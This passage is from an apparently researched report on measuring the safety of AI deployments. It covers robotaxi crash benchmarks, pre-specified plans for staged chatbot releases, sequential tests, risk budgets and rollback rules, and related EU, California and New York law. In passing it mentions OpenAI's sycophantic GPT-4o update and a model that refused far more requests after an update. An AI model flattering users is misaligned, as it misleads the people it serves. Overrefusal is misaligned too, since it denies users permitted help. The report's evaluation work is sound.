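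Critics also object to the mix of roads. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), a Bloomberg essay, quotes Henry Liu of the University of Michigan, who says it isn't fair to compare Waymo's driving on mostly slow urban streets with human driving in general. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the institute's study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Nobody has mileage by speed limit, so the study couldn't adjust for this. The study also compared Waymo's San Francisco service area with a region that includes Oakland.

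Slow city streets aren't necessarily safer per mile, though. Waymo says that dense areas generally have higher crash rates, and it weights its benchmark towards the places where its cars drive. It also corrects the injury benchmark for unreported crashes. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and the institute's is 1.27. Waymo's injury crash rate is 90% lower by its own method and 76% lower by the institute's. The two comparisons cover different periods, but the finding that Waymo has fewer injury crashes doesn't seem to depend on which benchmark is used.

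Another check is to compare an outcome that the system can't affect. Whether a car gets hit from behind depends largely on the driver behind it, so a fair benchmark should show little difference. Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40% less often than human drivers', although with only 13 such crashes the data are also compatible with no difference. If easier roads or missing reports explained the whole 40%, and the same bias affected every type of crash, Waymo's overall rate would be about 47% lower than the human rate instead of 68%. This assumption is pessimistic because smoother braking may prevent some rear-end crashes.

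Jang uses the same idea, with the number of times a vehicle is hit from behind standing in for mileage. In rear-end crashes above a minimum severity, human drivers hit another vehicle as often as they were hit. Automated cars hit another vehicle only 0.12 times for each time they were hit. Waymo accounts for most of the crashes in Jang's data, which also include other operators.

Empty cars make automated driving look better in injury comparisons than it should. About half of the Waymo cars in the institute's 64 crashes were empty, so they had no occupants to injure. Jang finds that this accounts for about 42% of the gap between automated and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that injure someone. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its airbag result is about as good as its injury result. For public health, having fewer people at risk may be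 a benefit, unless robotaxis add so many empty miles that total crashes rise.

Even a perfect benchmark would not show which system the crash record describes. Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for help, so the crash rate reflects the cars and staff together. The company also updates its software often. Zipper quotes Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, who thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo pools versions because splitting the miles would leave too little data for each. That is reasonable for judging the service so far, but not for judging next month's update.

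These comparisons aren't possible for most other companies, because they don't publish their mileage. Axios reports that the institute wants regulators to require them to. Jang's method can show that two fleets have different kinds of crashes, but not that one crashes less often.

Waymo's cars have been in too few fatal crashes to tell whether they are safer than human drivers on that measure. By early 2026, according to Zipper, they had been in two in about 127 million miles, without being directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, compared that with one death per 80 million miles for American drivers, which makes Waymo look worse than average, but a two-car crash that kills one person counts as one death and involves two drivers. In the institute's data, human drivers in Waymo's cities were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million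 miles, which would mean nearly three in 127 million.

Neither comparison means much with two events. For an 80% chance of detecting a halving of fatal crashes, a study would need about 1.2 billion miles at the institute's human rate, or about 2.1 billion at a rate of one per 80 million miles. Koopman gives similar estimates of 2 billion miles in Zipper's essay and 1 billion in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*.

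## Writing the plan before release

Waymo's cars looked either much safer or much more dangerous than human drivers, depending on which incident reports counted as crashes. An analyst who picks a definition after seeing the results can pick the one that gives the conclusion they want. The risk of a misleading result grows with the number of choices. If a new model makes no difference to safety and a team checks 20 unrelated outcomes, the team has a 40% chance of finding a statistically significant improvement in at least one of them.

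A pre-specified plan removes most of these choices. It is a dated document, written before release, that fixes the question, outcomes, analysis and decision rules. Depositing such a plan in a public registry is called preregistration. Wilder and Zhou (2025) point out in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* that many journals now require it for field experiments, but machine-learning conferences don't.

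Wilder and Zhou also distinguish pilots from trials. A pilot is a small test to find faults. The team can change anything as it goes, so the pilot's data usually can't show how well a system works. The plan can allow many changes in the 1% stage, which is a pilot, but almost none in the 50% stage, which is a trial.

### A specimen plan

Suppose a company wants to replace model A with model B in a chatbot with 200,000 adult users and a million conversations a week. A short plan might look like this.

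| Item | What the company writes down | Failure it prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimand | Effect on all adult users of moving from A to B, over four weeks | Answering an easier question, such as the effect on volunteers |
| Primary harm outcome | Confirmed harmful conversations per 1,000 users, now 7 in four weeks | Picking whichever outcome looks best |
| Margin | 1.75 more per 1,000 users (25%) | Calling any non-significant rise "no worse" |
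| Unit and allocation | Users, by hash with a new salt: 1% for a week, 10% for a week, 50% for four weeks | Choosing who goes first, or reshuffling users midway |
| Grader | Current grader and prompt; people read every flag without knowing the group | Mistaking a change in the grader for a change in harm |
| Model version | Weights, system prompt, filters and tools | Averaging over several different systems |
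| Baseline | The four weeks before the first stage | Comparing with an unusually bad month |
| Subgroups | The heaviest tenth of users; users who write in Spanish | Searching until some group shows a benefit |
| Analysis code | Finished, and tested on baseline data | Errors and convenient choices after the results arrive |
| Decision rules | Widen if the whole 95% interval for the increase is below 1.75. If not, switch back if it is entirely above zero, and otherwise extend once by two weeks | Treating an inconclusive result as good news |
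| Overrides | Any safety lead can halt the release; only the chief executive can widen it against the rules, in writing | Giving way to pressure at launch |
| Publication | Within 90 days, whatever the result | Publishing only good news |

Users average 20 conversations in four weeks, and 35 in every 100,000 conversations are harmful, which gives the 7 harmful conversations per 1,000 users. With 100,000 users per group and a design effect of 2.5, model B has about an 84% chance of passing if it is exactly as harmful as A. If the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, people will need to read about 5,400 flagged conversations in total. The two-week extension gives B another chance to pass, so the final rule needs a correction for repeated looks, which the next section covers.

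### Fixing the question

A workshop paper, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), sets out 33 guidelines for studies that randomly give some people access to an AI system. It suggests that researchers should be able to state a finding in one sentence that names the population, what the treatment group got, what the comparison group got, the outcome, the size of the change with its confidence interval, and the time period. A company can write that sentence before release and leave only the numbers blank. If the team can't agree on the wording, it hasn't settled the estimand.

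The guidelines call for a single primary outcome, but a safety team will care about more than one harm. Requiring the new model to pass on several outcomes gives a safe model more chances to fail. If there are five independent outcomes and a new model that is as harmful as the old one has an 84% chance of passing on each, it will pass on all five only 42% of the time. It's probably better to set formal margins for one or two harms and start a review if any other harm rises by a large amount.

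A worrying result for a subgroup should be enough to pause the release, but an encouraging one shouldn't be enough to announce a benefit. Suppose Spanish speakers are 5% of users and had an average rate of harm until the new model tripled it. The overall rate rises by only 10%, well inside the 25% margin, so the company has to look at Spanish speakers separately. But results for small groups are noisy, and the guidelines estimate that testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times the sample needed for the main effect. In the specimen, that would mean 16 weeks at 50%.

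### Keeping the model and the grader fixed

For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running studies of how much AI improves human performance. One of them, who worked on a cybersecurity study, noticed that a model refused many more requests after an update, and the researchers could no longer access the earlier version. If the update had come midway through a three-month study, they would have been "comparing apples and oranges".

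A developer can avoid this more easily than an outside researcher, because it controls the model. It has to hold fixed everything that shapes an answer, including the system prompt, the filters and the connected tools. Software can log a short fingerprint of this whole configuration with every conversation, which makes any change visible. A company that rents its model needs the supplier to promise to keep the version available throughout the study.

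Suppose model B produces 70 harmful conversations per 100,000 for two weeks, then 35 per 100,000 for the next two weeks, after a fix. The four-week average is 52.5, which is not the rate for either the faulty version or the one that users will keep. But the company can't leave a serious fault in place until the study ends. If the fix is a filter that works with both models, the company can add it to both groups on the same day. Paskov and colleagues explain that the comparison may then remain fair, but that it measures the effect of a changing system. If only B needs the fix, the company should restart the measurement period.

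If the company upgrades the grader in week three, scores from the baseline and the first two weeks can't be compared directly with later ones. To solve this, the company can store the conversations, regrade all of them with the new grader and report both sets of results, as the guidelines advise for any change of measure. The guidelines also suggest a minimum level of agreement between human graders, such as 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The physicians who rated visits in Penda Health's first study fell far short of that, so by this standard Penda would have had to clarify the criteria or train its raters further before starting.

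### Testing the code and settling who decides

The team can test its analysis code on the baseline period, when everybody had model A. It splits users at random into two pretend groups, runs the analysis, and repeats this 100 times. About five of the runs should show a significant difference by chance. If the code treats each user's conversations as independent and the design effect is 2.5, about 21 runs will. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites research that found non-trivial coding errors in about a quarter of articles, even in fields that require authors to share their data and code.

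Decision rules should cover inconclusive results, because these are the most likely results when a harm is rare. Without a written rule, a company will often end up widening the release anyway, as LinkedIn's software recommends after a week. In the specimen plan, the default is not to widen.

When OpenAI's leaders weighed good A/B results for the sycophantic GPT-4o update against testers' unease, they had no rule for whether experienced testers could stop a launch. A plan written before release could have included one. It wouldn't have shown that the testers were right, but whether testers can stop a launch is easier to decide before anyone has a launch date to defend.

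No plan anticipates everything, so somebody still has to be able to override the rules. It makes sense to let many people stop a release but very few widen one against the rules. If overrides require written reasons, the company can check a year later how often its overrides were right. Under the guidelines, researchers should document who had authority over design, analysis and publication, and flag support from companies whose products are under study. In a live release, one company usually has all these roles.

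Before they see the results, developers also have to promise to publish them. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with interviewees, three were unlikely to be published because of security or commercial concerns. One interviewee complained that model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside new models, often leave out basic details such as whether participants had a day or a week for a task.

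A company may not want to publish a plan that describes how its filters work. It can instead publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, a string of characters that would change if anyone altered a word, and release the text later. Readers can then confirm that the text matches the original plan, but the company could still publish hashes of ten plans and reveal only the one that gave a favorable result. An outside evaluator who holds and numbers every plan would prevent that.

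### What nobody can recover later

A company that forgets to write a plan before release can still write one before it looks at the results, but it can't go back and create missing records or groups.

Records of the untreated group are the easiest to lose. A company can regrade stored conversations a year later, but not ones it deleted after 30 days or never logged. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) similarly warns that information about a serious incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer hears of it. The plan should therefore set a retention period that lasts until the analysis is finished.

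Some baseline data can also come from old logs. Frontier Economics' *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024), written for the British government, advises evaluators to work out early which data they can collect retrospectively. Questionnaire answers have to be collected at the time, because a user can't say reliably in June how lonely they felt in March. The guidance also warns that people may change their behaviour in anticipation of a launch. If heavy users are waiting for an announced model, the last weeks before release are a poor baseline.

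Randomising the order of waves takes a few minutes, but it can't be done once the company has let its keenest customers go first. The team may be tempted to redraw the order until a favoured customer comes out near the top. To prevent this, it can fix the list of sites, then take the random seed from a public lottery draw on a later date named in the plan.

The old model also has to keep running. In the specimen, model A handles half a million conversations a week throughout the 50% stage and must be able to take back all the traffic at short notice. A company short of computing power will want to retire A on the day B launches, so the plan has to reserve hardware for it. If the comparison is with staff who work without AI, the equivalent step is to write down, before the launch, exactly how they work, as Frontier Economics recommends.

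### Advice from trials with recruited participants

The guidelines and the interviews are both about studies that recruit people, mostly to find out whether AI helps them do something. The studies in the interviews had a median of 110 participants, far too few to measure a harm that affects a few people in every thousand. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves a study, according to the paper that presents them. Much of the advice still applies to live releases, but some of it needs changing.

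| Advice for recruited trials | In a live release |
| --- | --- |
| Collect baseline data before randomising | Applies, and logs make it cheap |
| Measure harms in both groups with the same instruments | Applies |
| Keep the control group away from AI | Matters less when the comparison group has the old model, though people can still use a rival's chatbot |
| Give both groups the same interface | Applies when testing a model, but not when the new interface is part of the release |
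| Publish data on each participant | Unsafe for private conversations; publish the code and the counts for each group |
| Get explicit consent from everyone | Would leave out most users |

For new claims about AI's effects, the guidelines recommend a significance threshold of p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, with some leeway for large registered studies. That is sensible for a company claiming that its safeguard works, but it would be a mistake to use it for detecting harm, because a strict threshold makes a real rise easier to miss. At the stricter threshold, the study in the earlier example of a 50% rise would need 380,000 conversations per group instead of 224,000.

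Recruited trials are also slow. A 2025 trial run with Active Site, a research organisation, randomly assigned 153 novices to do molecular biology laboratory tasks for eight weeks with either AI or only the internet. There were signs that AI helped with individual steps, but it had no significant effect on whether people completed all three core tasks. In a February 2026 essay published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, one of the people who ran the trial wrote that a team of four had spent more than a year preparing it, and that developers launched four new frontier models during the eight weeks. According to the essay, companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

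A live release avoids most of that delay because the users are already there. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called phased rollouts an underused opportunity for experiments, and an easy one, because companies can't give a new product to everybody at once anyway. Only one of the 16 interviewees worked at an AI company, so this is probably an outsider's view of how easy such experiments would be.

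Even so, a model can be replaced before a live study ends. OpenAI replaced GPT-5 after 14 weeks, which is long enough for the six-week specimen but not for six months of watching for dependence. The METR essay proposes running careful trials about twice a year and using them to check the quick tests that accompany every release. Developers could do the same for slow harms by running one long comparison every six months and relying on faster outcomes in between.

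The essay limits this proposal to releases that a company can reverse. If a trial finds a problem with a model that runs on the company's own computers, the company can still tighten its safeguards. It can't recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded, so any staged measurement has to finish before the company publishes the weights.

The trial's organisers also recorded experts' predictions in advance, so they know that the result surprised most of the experts. A release team could do the same in an afternoon by writing its forecasts of the harm rate into the plan. The essay also recommends building safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, because they take months to develop. For a staged release, that means having the stronger filter ready before the 1% stage begins.

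About 40% of the trial's participants never uploaded an image, although doing so might have helped them troubleshoot experiments. People who want to misuse a model also take time to learn how, so data from the first weeks of a release may understate later misuse.

### Whether it is fair to randomise

Unlike people who join a trial, users in a live comparison usually don't know they are being studied, unless they have read the terms of service closely. The guidelines call for informed consent by an active choice, with no pre-ticked boxes. A chatbot company that followed this rule would study only the users who opted in.

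The best argument for randomising without individual consent is that companies don't ask for consent to ordinary updates. If it's acceptable to give an untested model to everyone, it's hard to see why giving it to a random half would be worse. In the specimen, if model B raises harm by 50%, giving it to a random half for four weeks will cause about 350 extra harmful conversations. If the company releases B to everyone and doesn't notice the problem for a year, it will cause about 9,100. When a company can't serve everybody at once, a lottery also seems fairer than giving access to whoever pays most.

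Critics can reply that consent involves more than the number of people harmed. Some people would object to strangers grading their conversations, or to being randomly assigned a version of the model while they are in distress. The comparison with ordinary updates also assumes that the company would have released the model anyway. If the company tests less beforehand because it plans to run a live experiment, users bear risks that paid testers could have taken.

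The argument for randomising depends on real uncertainty about which version is better, which medical researchers call equipoise. Without that uncertainty, the experiment exposes users to avoidable harm. If a safeguard halves harm, withholding it from half the users for four weeks would allow about 350 harmful conversations that the company could have prevented. When a safeguard already has good evidence behind it, the company should accept never learning the exact size of its effect.

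Cases in between can use gentler designs. Frontier Economics suggests randomising when people get access, so that nobody misses out for good, or randomising encouragement. For example, all users could have the option of break reminders, while a random half also get a message suggesting that they turn them on. Randomising encouragement withholds nothing, but it needs a much larger sample. If the message raises use from 10% to 30%, the difference between the groups is only a fifth of the effect of the reminders, and detecting it takes about 25 times as many people.

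Wilder and Zhou argue that researchers have an obligation to learn as much as possible from field experiments, because these experiments affect people directly. A stage too small to detect the harm being studied exposes people to risk, and the company learns little from it. Frontier Economics recommends that evaluators who plan to withhold a system consult an ethics committee while they are still designing the study. The committee should probably ask first whether the study is large enough to be worth running.

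### What the law asks for

The rules on advanced AI in the EU, California and New York require developers to watch for harm after release, but their monitoring and reporting duties don't require a comparison group.

Developers of general-purpose models can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026. Under the Code, developers of the models with the greatest risks agree to assess them continuously by running quick evaluations at chosen trigger points, monitoring the model once it is on the market and taking serious incidents into account. These steps don't include a comparison of users who have the model with users who don't. But the Code lists user access as an example of a trigger point,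 so a developer could set trigger points at its 1%, 10% and 50% stages and make that comparison at each.

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, which include some used in hiring or medicine. Standard Intelligence's *Post-Market Monitoring* summarises Article 72, which requires providers to collect, document and analyse relevant data throughout a system's life. A provider can do this with one group of users and no comparison group.

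California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four duties for certain developers: publishing a safety framework, posting a report before releasing a new model, sending the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and reporting critical safety incidents. None of these duties requires the kind of comparison needed to measure a deployment's causal effect on safety. A California Assembly committee analysis described the bill's approach as "very light-touch", with transparency as the means of ensuring safety.

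New York's version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess whether their safeguards work. A randomised stage would be a good way to test the safeguards, but the Act doesn't require one. From 2028, a state office will publish anonymised information about incidents every year. Unless it also publishes how many people used each model and what happened to similar people who didn't, this information won't show which models made harm more common.

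OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets both the Californian law and the European Code. It lists classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations for monitoring after launch. It uses an explicit comparison only for a model's capabilities. One of its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons depends on how much a model helps a novice relative to the tools available in 2021.

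The gap has a reasonable explanation. The RAISE Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Neither group in a staged release is likely to experience such an incident, so comparing the groups would not measure this risk directly. A comparison could still show how often each version gives dangerous answers. Comparing users can also measure flattery, dependence and distress, but these mostly fall outside these definitions.

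The RAISE Act also penalises a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company that put a randomised comparison into its framework would be legally bound to carry it out. That would make the promise more credible, but it would also give the company's lawyers a reason to leave the comparison out.

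## Monitoring the rollout and deciding to widen, hold or roll back

A company can't wait until the end of a four-week stage to look at its harm data, because it may need to switch back to the old version in the first week. But each look is another chance to mistake noise for harm. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if the analyst runs it once. Suppose two versions are equally harmful, and the analyst tests all the data so far at five evenly spaced points, stopping at the first significant difference. The chance of a false alarm is then about 14%, and with ten looks it is about 19%.

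The false positive rate keeps rising for as long as the analyst keeps checking the results. An analyst who checks constantly, with no limit on the data, is certain to find a significant difference between two identical versions eventually (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015, *Always Valid Inference*). *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports that in simulated survey experiments with no true effect, constant checking had produced a false positive in about 35% of runs by the time 2,500 people had answered.

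### Three ways to check often

The oldest remedy is to fix the number of looks at the data in advance and divide the 5% false-positive rate among them. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes the usual ways of doing this for five looks. Pocock's bounds require about p < 0.016 at every look. Peto's require p < 0.001 at the first four looks and p < 0.05 at the last. O'Brien and Fleming's start extremely strict and relax to about p < 0.04 at the last look.

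If the looks may come at uneven times, the analyst can use a spending function, which sets how much of the test's 5% false positive rate may be used by the time a fraction t of the planned data is in. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives functions that approximate Pocock's bounds and O'Brien and Fleming's. For a 5% test, these are 0.05 × ln(1 + 1.718t) and 2 × (1 − Φ(1.96 ÷ √t)) respectively, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

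| Share of planned data | False-alarm budget used, Pocock type | False-alarm budget used, O'Brien–Fleming type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.5% | 0.001% |
| 40% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| 80% | 4.3% | 2.8% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% |

At each look, software finds the threshold that makes the total chance of a false alarm so far equal to the figure in the table. The Pocock type is better for catching harm early, because the O'Brien–Fleming type can stop the release at the first look only if the difference is more than four standard errors.

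Both need a planned end. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, note that the analyst can't collect more data after the last look, even if the answer is still unclear. The specimen plan for replacing model A with model B breaks this rule by allowing a two-week extension. If B is worse by exactly the margin, the plan should pass it only 2.5% of the time, but the second chance to pass raises this to about 3.7%. The company can fix this by treating weeks four and six as two planned looks and using a 97% interval at each instead of 95%.

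The mixture sequential probability ratio test doesn't need a planned end. It works like this:

1. For one possible size of effect, the analyst calculates how many times more probable the data are with that effect than with no effect.
2. The analyst averages this ratio over a range of possible effects, giving more weight to the plausible ones.
3. The analyst recalculates the average whenever data arrive, and stops if it reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% test.

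The average starts at 1. If the versions are equally harmful, its expected next value always equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of turning $1 into $20, however long the game lasts. The test therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

At each look, a confidence sequence gives the interval of effect sizes that the same test has not rejected. With 95% probability, the true effect lies inside all of these intervals, from the first look to the last. An ordinary 95% interval gives that guarantee only for a single look.

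### Weekly counts of a harm

Suppose a company gives a new version to a random 10% of users and keeps another random 10% on the old version for comparison. Each week it counts the people in each group who have had at least one harmful conversation since the stage began. Counting each person once prevents a single heavy user from adding ten cases to the count.

Lindon and Malek's method needs only these counts. If the versions are equally harmful, the next case is equally likely to come from either group, so any particular sequence of n cases has a probability of 1/2ⁿ. Now suppose the new version produces some other share of the cases, and the analyst treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. The average probability of a sequence with x cases on the new version is then 1 ÷ [(n + 1) × C(n, x)], where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x cases out of n. Dividing one by the other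 gives

mixture ratio = 2ⁿ ÷ [(n + 1) × C(n, x)]

| Week | Cases so far, old version | Cases so far, new version | Ordinary p-value | Mixture ratio | 95% confidence sequence for new ÷ old |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 21 | 28 | 0.32 | 0.3 | 0.55 to 3.36 |
| 2 | 40 | 62 | 0.03 | 1.3 | 0.82 to 3.03 |
| 3 | 62 | 95 | 0.008 | 3.2 | 0.91 to 2.65 |
| 4 | 82 | 133 | 0.0005 | 37 | 1.03 to 2.61 |

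An analyst running an ordinary test every week would declare harm in week 2. Pocock's bounds for four planned looks, which require about p < 0.018, would stop the release in week 3. The mixture test would stop it in week 4, when the ratio passes 20 and the confidence sequence excludes 1. The mixture test is slower partly because it gives weight to implausible possibilities, such as the new version producing 99% of the cases. Concentrating the weight near an even split, as Lindon and Malek suggest, would raise the week 3 ratio to about 7, still below 20.

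The method allows the rate of harm to rise and fall over the stage, as long as it changes by the same proportion in both groups. A company that counts conversations instead of people also has to allow for repeat users. In *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, Uber researchers Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019) found that a sequential test gave too many false alarms on real data when it treated every observation as independent. They fixed this by splitting users into ten random parts, recalculating the average with each part left out in turn, and using the spread of the ten results to better estimate the variance.

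A sequential test, which can be stopped at any time, can need more data than a test run once. By a formula that Zhao and colleagues fitted to simulations, a sequential test could take 360,000 conversations per group to detect a rise from 35 to 52.5 harmful conversations per 100,000 with 80% power, compared with 224,000 for a test run once. But the sequential test would stop after about 222,000 on average, and after about 67,000 if the harmful rate had doubled. When Johari and colleagues compared the two approaches on more than 40,000 commercial experiments, the sequential test sometimes needed two or three times as much data as a fixed test planned for exactly the right effect size, but usually much less when the planned effect size was off by 30% or 50%.

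A canary can detect a problem very quickly when the events it counts are common. Lindon and Malek describe a canary at a streaming company that counted how often videos started successfully. It took less than a second to detect a bug affecting about 60% of devices. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) reports that such tests can stop a canary automatically at Netflix. A chatbot company can do the same for crashes and failed filters, but a harm that produces 20 cases a week is too rare to detect this quickly.

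### Letting a risk budget set the pace

Zhao and colleagues' framework moves a feature through stages such as 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 100% of users, with a comparison group as large as the treated group until the last stage. A mixture test runs throughout and alerts the developers if the feature looks worse. If it raises no alert, one of three rules decides how fast to widen:

- The time-based rule follows a fixed schedule.
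- The power-based rule gives the next stage enough users to detect the smallest worsening the company cares about, or the worsening seen so far if that is larger. A cap limits each step.
- The risk-based rule widens as far as it can while keeping the chance of losing more than a set amount, C, below a set probability, R.

For harm, C is the number of extra harmful conversations the company will tolerate. After each stage, the algorithm updates its estimate of the extra harm per conversation, which has a mean m and a standard deviation s. The total number of conversations that the new version may handle by the end of the next stage is

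N = C ÷ (m + z × s)

where z is 1.28 if R is 10%. The next stage gets N minus the conversations already handled. The rule never reduces the new version's share and never takes it above 50%. The final step to everyone requires enough data to detect the worsening the company cares about.

Suppose C is 50, R is 10%, and each version has handled 100,000 conversations, of which 35 were harmful on the old version and 40 on the new. With almost no prior information, m is 5 per 100,000 and s is about 8.7. N is then about 310,000, and the new version has already handled 100,000 conversations, so the next stage can have about 210,000. If 55 conversations on the new version had been harmful instead of 40, the next stage could have only about 55,000.

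Zhao and colleagues tested the rules on a week of real data to which they had added an artificial worsening of about 5%. All three rules caught it at least 97% of the time. The risk-based rule took 44 hours on average, compared with 58 for the slower of two fixed schedules, and it completed harmless releases in 52 hours instead of 67. But it exceeded the loss limit in 12% of runs, the same as the slower schedule. The faster schedule exceeded it in 22%. The outcome in this test was about 2,000 times as common as harm is in the chatbot example, so a safety team is unlikely to get answers within hours. Zhao and colleagues recommend starting with a fixed schedule, which is probably right for most AI developers too.

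Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, make the budget cover the whole release. The company chooses a budget, B, and a tolerance, which is the highest acceptable probability of exceeding B. The cost is the sum of Y(1) − Y(0) over everyone who got the new version, which the algorithm estimates with the help of the comparison group. Before each stage, it

1. gives the stage part of the tolerance. With a 5% tolerance and five equal parts, each stage gets 1 − 0.95^(1/5), or about 1%.
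2. updates its estimates of the average outcome on each version.
3. predicts the total cost if k more users get the new version, as a normal distribution with mean μ(k) and standard deviation σ(k).
4. picks the largest k for which (B − μ(k)) ÷ σ(k) is at least 2.3, the value that leaves a 1% chance of exceeding the budget.

The last step reduces to a quadratic equation, so it needs no simulation. If no k satisfies the condition, nobody gets the new version in that stage. At most half of all users can get it. The software assigns each user to the new version with probability k divided by the expected number of users. A company can also keep part of the budget for later stages. In simulations of a feature that was harmful at first and then improved, doing so got the feature to 50% of users sooner.

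Li and colleagues compared the algorithm with a six-stage release at LinkedIn. They couldn't use individual members' data, so they simulated it from each stage's averages and variances, with the population scaled down 10,000-fold. LinkedIn's data scientists had widened the release without an explicit budget. Their schedule roughly matched the one the algorithm produced with a budget of 1,500 units, a limit of 400 in the early stages and a tolerance of 1%. This suggests that a company could work out how much risk it implicitly accepted in past releases. It doesn't show that the algorithm would have done better. The feature also changed the outcome by about 0.3% or less at every stage, so the release hardly tested the budget.

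The algorithm exceeded its budget in about 1.2% of 5,000 simulated releases with a steady effect, well below the 5% tolerance. It failed to control the risk when the effect got worse at every stage, because it predicts the next stage from earlier ones. Dependence on a companion chatbot would probably get worse in this way. A company also needs a separate budget for each kind of harm, since 50 extra rude jokes are not as harmful as 50 extra answers that help someone make a weapon. When there are several outcomes, Zhao and colleagues suggest calculating the stage size that each one allows and using the smallest.

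### Stopping on weaker evidence than widening

A company should need less evidence to stop a rollout than to widen it. If it rolls back a harmless version by mistake, it loses a few weeks, whereas giving a harmful version to everyone lets the harm continue until somebody notices.

Medical researchers have argued for decades about how much evidence should stop a trial. Tyson, Pedroza and colleagues (2016), in *Stopping guidelines for an effectiveness trial*, think that stopping for harm should probably require less evidence than stopping for benefit, and the protocol for *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)* adopts their view. The protocol for *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety* of chloroquine and other drugs sets the threshold for harm at about 2.4 standard errors at each of three looks at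 the data, and the threshold for benefit at 4.3, 3.0 and 2.4 standard errors at the first, second and third looks.

Not everyone agrees that weak evidence of harm should stop a trial. *DOuble SEquential External Defibrillation for Refractory Ventricular Fibrillation (DOSE VF)*, a trial of ways to restart the heart, planned to stop for harm only at p < 0.0005. Tyson and colleagues themselves warn that early signs of harm tend to be exaggerated, and that abandoning a good treatment because of them hurts future patients. Wrongly halting a better safeguard also does harm, because people are left with the weaker one for longer. The case for stopping early is stronger for an ordinary model update, because the old version works and is still running.

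Holding is cheaper than rolling back and can need even less evidence. For the specimen plan, reasonable rules might be:

| Decision | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- |
| Hold at the current share | More harm on the new version, with an ordinary p-value below 0.10 |
| Roll back | A mixture ratio of at least 10 with more harm on the new version, or a severe incident that reviewers trace to it |
| Widen to everyone | The whole 97% interval for the increase in harm lies below the margin |

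Under these rules, the weekly counts above would lead to a hold in week 2 and a rollback in week 4. The rules require strong evidence of safety only before full release. A 1% stage can almost never rule out a 25% rise in a rare harm, so a company that required this at every step would almost never get past the first. Decisions to widen up to 50% therefore have to rely on a risk budget and the absence of an alarm.

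For full release, "no harm detected" isn't enough. Suppose the margin is 8.75 extra harmful conversations per 100,000, a 25% rise from 35. Ignoring repeat users, two stages might end like this:

- After 100,000 conversations on each version, 35 are harmful on the old version and 40 on the new. The estimated increase is 5 per 100,000, with a 95% interval from −12 to +22. The company has detected no harm, but a rise of 60% would fit the data.
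- After 2 million conversations on each version, 700 are harmful on the old version and 710 on the new. The estimated increase is 0.5 per 100,000, with an interval from −3.2 to +4.2. This rules out a rise as large as the margin.

These intervals are valid for a single look at the data. With the setting that Zhao and colleagues recommend, intervals that stay valid under constant checking are about 1.6 times as wide, and the wider interval for the larger stage still excludes the margin.

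A release can also get stuck on hold. Suppose that after four weeks, model B appears to cause 1.0 extra harmful conversations per 1,000 users, against a margin of 1.75. If that estimate is exactly right, B has only about a 14% chance of passing after the two extra weeks. If B is really no worse than A, its chance is about 55%. Medical researchers call this chance conditional power and, according to Ciolino and colleagues, usually consider a trial futile when it falls below a limit between 10% and 20%. The company can set a limit in its plan and return to the old version if conditional power falls below it.

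Ciolino and colleagues advise trial boards to treat statistical bounds as guides rather than binding rules. They also advise limiting access to interim results to an independent board and one statistician. A company can do something similar by giving the running comparison to a small group that isn't responsible for the launch date. That group needs to be able to roll back quickly. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the previous GPT-4o in April 2025, so a company should rehearse the rollback during the 1% stage.

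### Severe incidents and late reports

One catastrophe will not produce a significant result in any test of averages. If two versions get equal traffic and are equally dangerous, a severe case has a 50% chance of occurring on the new one. The company would need six cases, all on the new version, to get a two-sided p-value below 5%.

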